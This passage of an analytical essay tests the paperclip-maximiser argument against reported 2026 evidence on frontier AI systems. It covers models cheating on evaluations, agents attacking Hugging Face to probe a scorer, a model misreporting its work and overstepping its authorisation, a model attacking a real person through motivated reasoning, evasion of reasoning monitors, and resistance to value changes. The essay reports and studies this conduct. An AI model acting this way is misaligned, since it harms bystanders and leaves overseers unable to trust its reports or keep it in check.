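The stability may arise because models repeat familiar phrases about values whenever somebody asks them to describe themselves. This explanation is simpler than goal preservation, which defenders of the fixed-goal model might infer from the stability. GPT-4o kept the common vocabulary of values through more than 100 rounds of changes that an independent judge could not tell apart, which doesn't look much like the model examining a goal. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* also cautions that stable statements do not guarantee stable behaviour. These values came from training meant to make models helpful and acceptable, so keeping them is little evidence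 about whether a model would keep a trivial goal.

Mazeika and colleagues examined how models rate changes to their own preferences. If a model gives one outcome a utility of 3 and another a utility of 1, a future in which it prefers the second would reverse a difference of 2. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to futures that would reverse bigger differences. Omohundro's argument predicts this pattern, but a model could also have picked it up from human writing, in which people seldom welcome someone rewriting their values. Mazeika and colleagues say that the ratings do not show models actively resisting change, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that models would resist. But Arike and colleagues note that some models have tried to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to.

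Language models that choose their own goals show little sign of a fixed ambition or of much reflection. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used an experiment from psychology in which participants decide what to practise. People typically explored widely and made progress. Most of the models chose easy goals more often than people did, repeated the same choice more often, and favoured the first goal on the list. These results give little support to the critics' hope that a mind free to choose its goals will choose worthwhile ones.

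To test that hope more fairly, researchers could train models of several sizes to pursue a trivial goal, check that it governs their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and then let the models examine the goal and decide whether to keep it. If the critics are right, larger models should give up the goal more often, even when nothing in their training favoured better goals. Defenders of the optimiser model would expect size to make no such difference, or to make the goal harder to change. The researchers would have to judge the models by what they did afterwards, since a model can criticise its goal and still pursue it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) offers part of a method for this by comparing the values a model says it would encourage with the advice it writes, both immediately and after four steps of reasoning. The training data would be the hardest part, because a model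 that has read people's opinions of paperclip maximisers may reject the goal simply by repeating those opinions.

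## What frontier systems have done in use and in testing

Until somebody runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is what the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, have already done. Some have pursued very small aims, such as passing a test, with considerable skill. Whether this makes them early examples of fixed-goal optimisers depends on why they pursued those aims, which is much harder to establish than what they did.

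### Cheating for a score

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol's result depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

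| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest is roughly the same as the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. After METR removed the attempts that involved cheating, several of the long tasks had none left.

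To cheat like this, a model has to work out how the test operates and then prioritise passing it over following its rules. Sol may do this because its final goal is a high score, but training that rewards passing tests could also produce a habit of getting tests to pass by any available means, with no wish for high scores in general. Suppose a model that wanted only high scores would cheat on an impossible task 90% of the time, and a model with the habit would do so 80% of the time. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, seeing the model cheat would raise the probability of the first to only 53%.

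The two explanations predict different reactions to a reminder of the rules. A model that optimised only for a high score would ignore the reminder unless it made detection seem more likely, whereas a model that cheated out of habit might stop. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on *Utility Engineering*, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. This suggests that some of the cheating is a weak habit.

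Companies' training methods also seem to matter a great deal. On CheatBench, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok.

### An attack to learn how a test was marked

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in their report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less interested in stealing the answers.

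Of the cases here, this one most resembles the paperclip maximiser, with its great ability and trivial aim. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent, whose reasoning is quoted in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), acknowledged that the action was out of scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other agent considered the activity malicious and refused to take part.

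The agents' exact goals are harder to determine. Some ran experiments that put their own test results at risk so that the others could learn from the outcome. Suppose such an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by one percentage point each. Giving up 0.02 expected passes to gain 2 makes sense for an agent that counts everyone's passes, but not for one that cares only about its own. But some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so even a selfish agent would have lost little by helping. The agents may also have been imitating how people behave in teams.

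### Persistence against restraint

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation.

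The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. An agent trained to persist may treat a limit as another obstacle. This somewhat supports the default claim, because developers who want only a hard-working assistant may unintentionally make a system more single-minded.

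On the other hand, OpenAI noticed the problem and withheld the model, as one would expect if disobedient products lose money. But it launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new model's system card, OpenAI's description of its abilities and risks. OpenAI found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work.

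The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but carried it out anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

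These figures reflect both how willing each model was to attempt an attack and how able it was to succeed. They would have been almost the same if Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. AISI also tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behaviour.

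### The character developers want

Some developers publish a description of the character they are trying to create. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Carlsmith, whose case for AI that turns down power was discussed earlier, is one of its two lead authors, and several Claude models are listed as contributors.

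Anthropic's approach partly resembles the critics' view of intelligence. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to show good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. But the company also gives safety priority over Claude's own ethics because it worries that its attempt to instil good values will fail, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

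The constitution is evidence that a leading developer is trying to build a system with many values, very unlike a paperclip maximiser, but it is weaker evidence that the attempt has worked. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document. Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check, which can teach the models to look for loopholes regardless of the constitution.

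An online guide, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic showed four models the whole constitution and asked each 25 times whether they endorsed it, what they would change and which provision was weakest. Mythos Preview answered "yes" in its first sentence all 25 times.

This shows the answer is stable, but a model trained on a document might well endorse it without examining it. Asking the model to name the document's weakest provision at least invites criticism. A stricter check would be to ask the same questions of a similar model trained on a constitution with worse values and see whether it objected.

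### Agreeing that it is harmful, then doing it

AISI compared what another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, said about an action with what it then did. In an earlier test, the model had carried out an unauthorised attack that involved deceiving a real person but caused no real-world harm. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the follow-up. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make it clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

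The edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead. It often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never gave a false reason to think the target was real, as it would sometimes have done if its errors were random. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning" and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

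Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but accepted that the behaviour pointed to wider problems with how the model acts in tests.

The result counts against the hope that a more capable model will act on its own moral judgements, since Mythos 5 gave good moral advice and didn't follow it. But the researchers asked it about the attack, which was a means to its assigned task, and not about whether the task was worth doing. The model also seems to have needed an excuse, whereas a paperclip maximiser could accept that its victim was real and attack anyway. A system that has to deceive itself before it does harm presumably has some motive against doing harm, even if that motive is too weak to stop it.

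When a model's statements about its values conflict with its behaviour, the behaviour should count for more, because the danger comes from what systems do. Statements about values are also easy to train, since checking the wording of an answer is much easier for developers than checking what a model would do in every situation.

### A petty goal or a passing task?

People who fear superintelligence can read this evidence as showing powerful systems pursuing a trivial goal. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, pointed out that about a thousand agents made up the "Swarm" behind the Hugging Face attack. He said that companies that automate their AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger, and he put the chance of that automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. On this reading, it is not reassuring that the agents only cared about a test, because their trivial aim did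 not limit what they were willing to do. AI capabilities are also still growing, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that those relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

The economist Daron Acemoglu instead argues in the Korea Times article that companies have produced a "distorted intelligence" by training models relentlessly on narrow measures, such as how many simple tasks they complete or whether users approve of their answers. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better.

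One detail of the Hugging Face case supports the view that these systems are brittle. The agents put enormous effort and ingenuity into getting round a check that they believed was part of the scoring. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

The agents may also have attacked without having a final goal. The test gave them their aim, and the attack subsided after many of their runs had ended and they had found little about the scorer. To show that the agents valued scores for their own sake, one would need to see them pursue scores in unrelated work, even when that meant doing the task less well.

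A system pursuing a short-lived task can still do a lot of damage. It has reason to gain access and avoid interference whenever its aim lasts long enough for these to be useful, and in this case a few days was enough. Even lumpenspace, who doubts that trivial goals would survive a long competition, expects most of the near-term danger to come from cruder systems.

The incidents count somewhat against Müller and Cannon's view that a system with broad abilities would also question its goals and act on its conclusions. The agents' skills were broad enough for hundreds of them to organise themselves, and they continued even though they understood the ethical objection. Müller and Cannon could fairly answer that this is still some way from general intelligence, and that the agents objected to a method but never asked whether the test mattered. That would mean current systems are dangerous because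 they don't yet reflect enough, but it leaves open whether better ones would.

### Why incident reports cannot settle it

Incident reports leave out agents that considered breaking the rules and decided against it. Suppose that in a million runs, agents break the rules 500 times and drop a plan to break them 5,000 times. A reader of the published incidents would see up to 500 cases in which an agent seemed single-minded and none of the 5,000 in which it changed its mind. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones. Such a log would make failures easier to count, but it would also have to cover ordinary runs to show how often agents change their minds.

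Investigators also have to infer the agents' motives. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. The researchers relied on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, in about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

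Mythos 5's excuses show that written reasoning can be a poor guide to why a model acts as it does, and this problem may get worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR had anticipated this problem in its assessment of Sol. It was reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, but said it could become more worried if later models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

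The developers also control most of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact anything that was not public. They could not question the main model involved. Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They say OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited them back to see more data. They also admit that they made some decisions about the report partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, though they stand by its conclusions.

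Senator Josh Hawley, who opened his own investigation, complained to OpenAI that the public knew only what the company had disclosed and allowed its chosen auditors to examine, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Anthropic presents the same difficulty. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Neither group of reviewers worked from the training records, which would probably be the best evidence for distinguishing a final goal from a habit.
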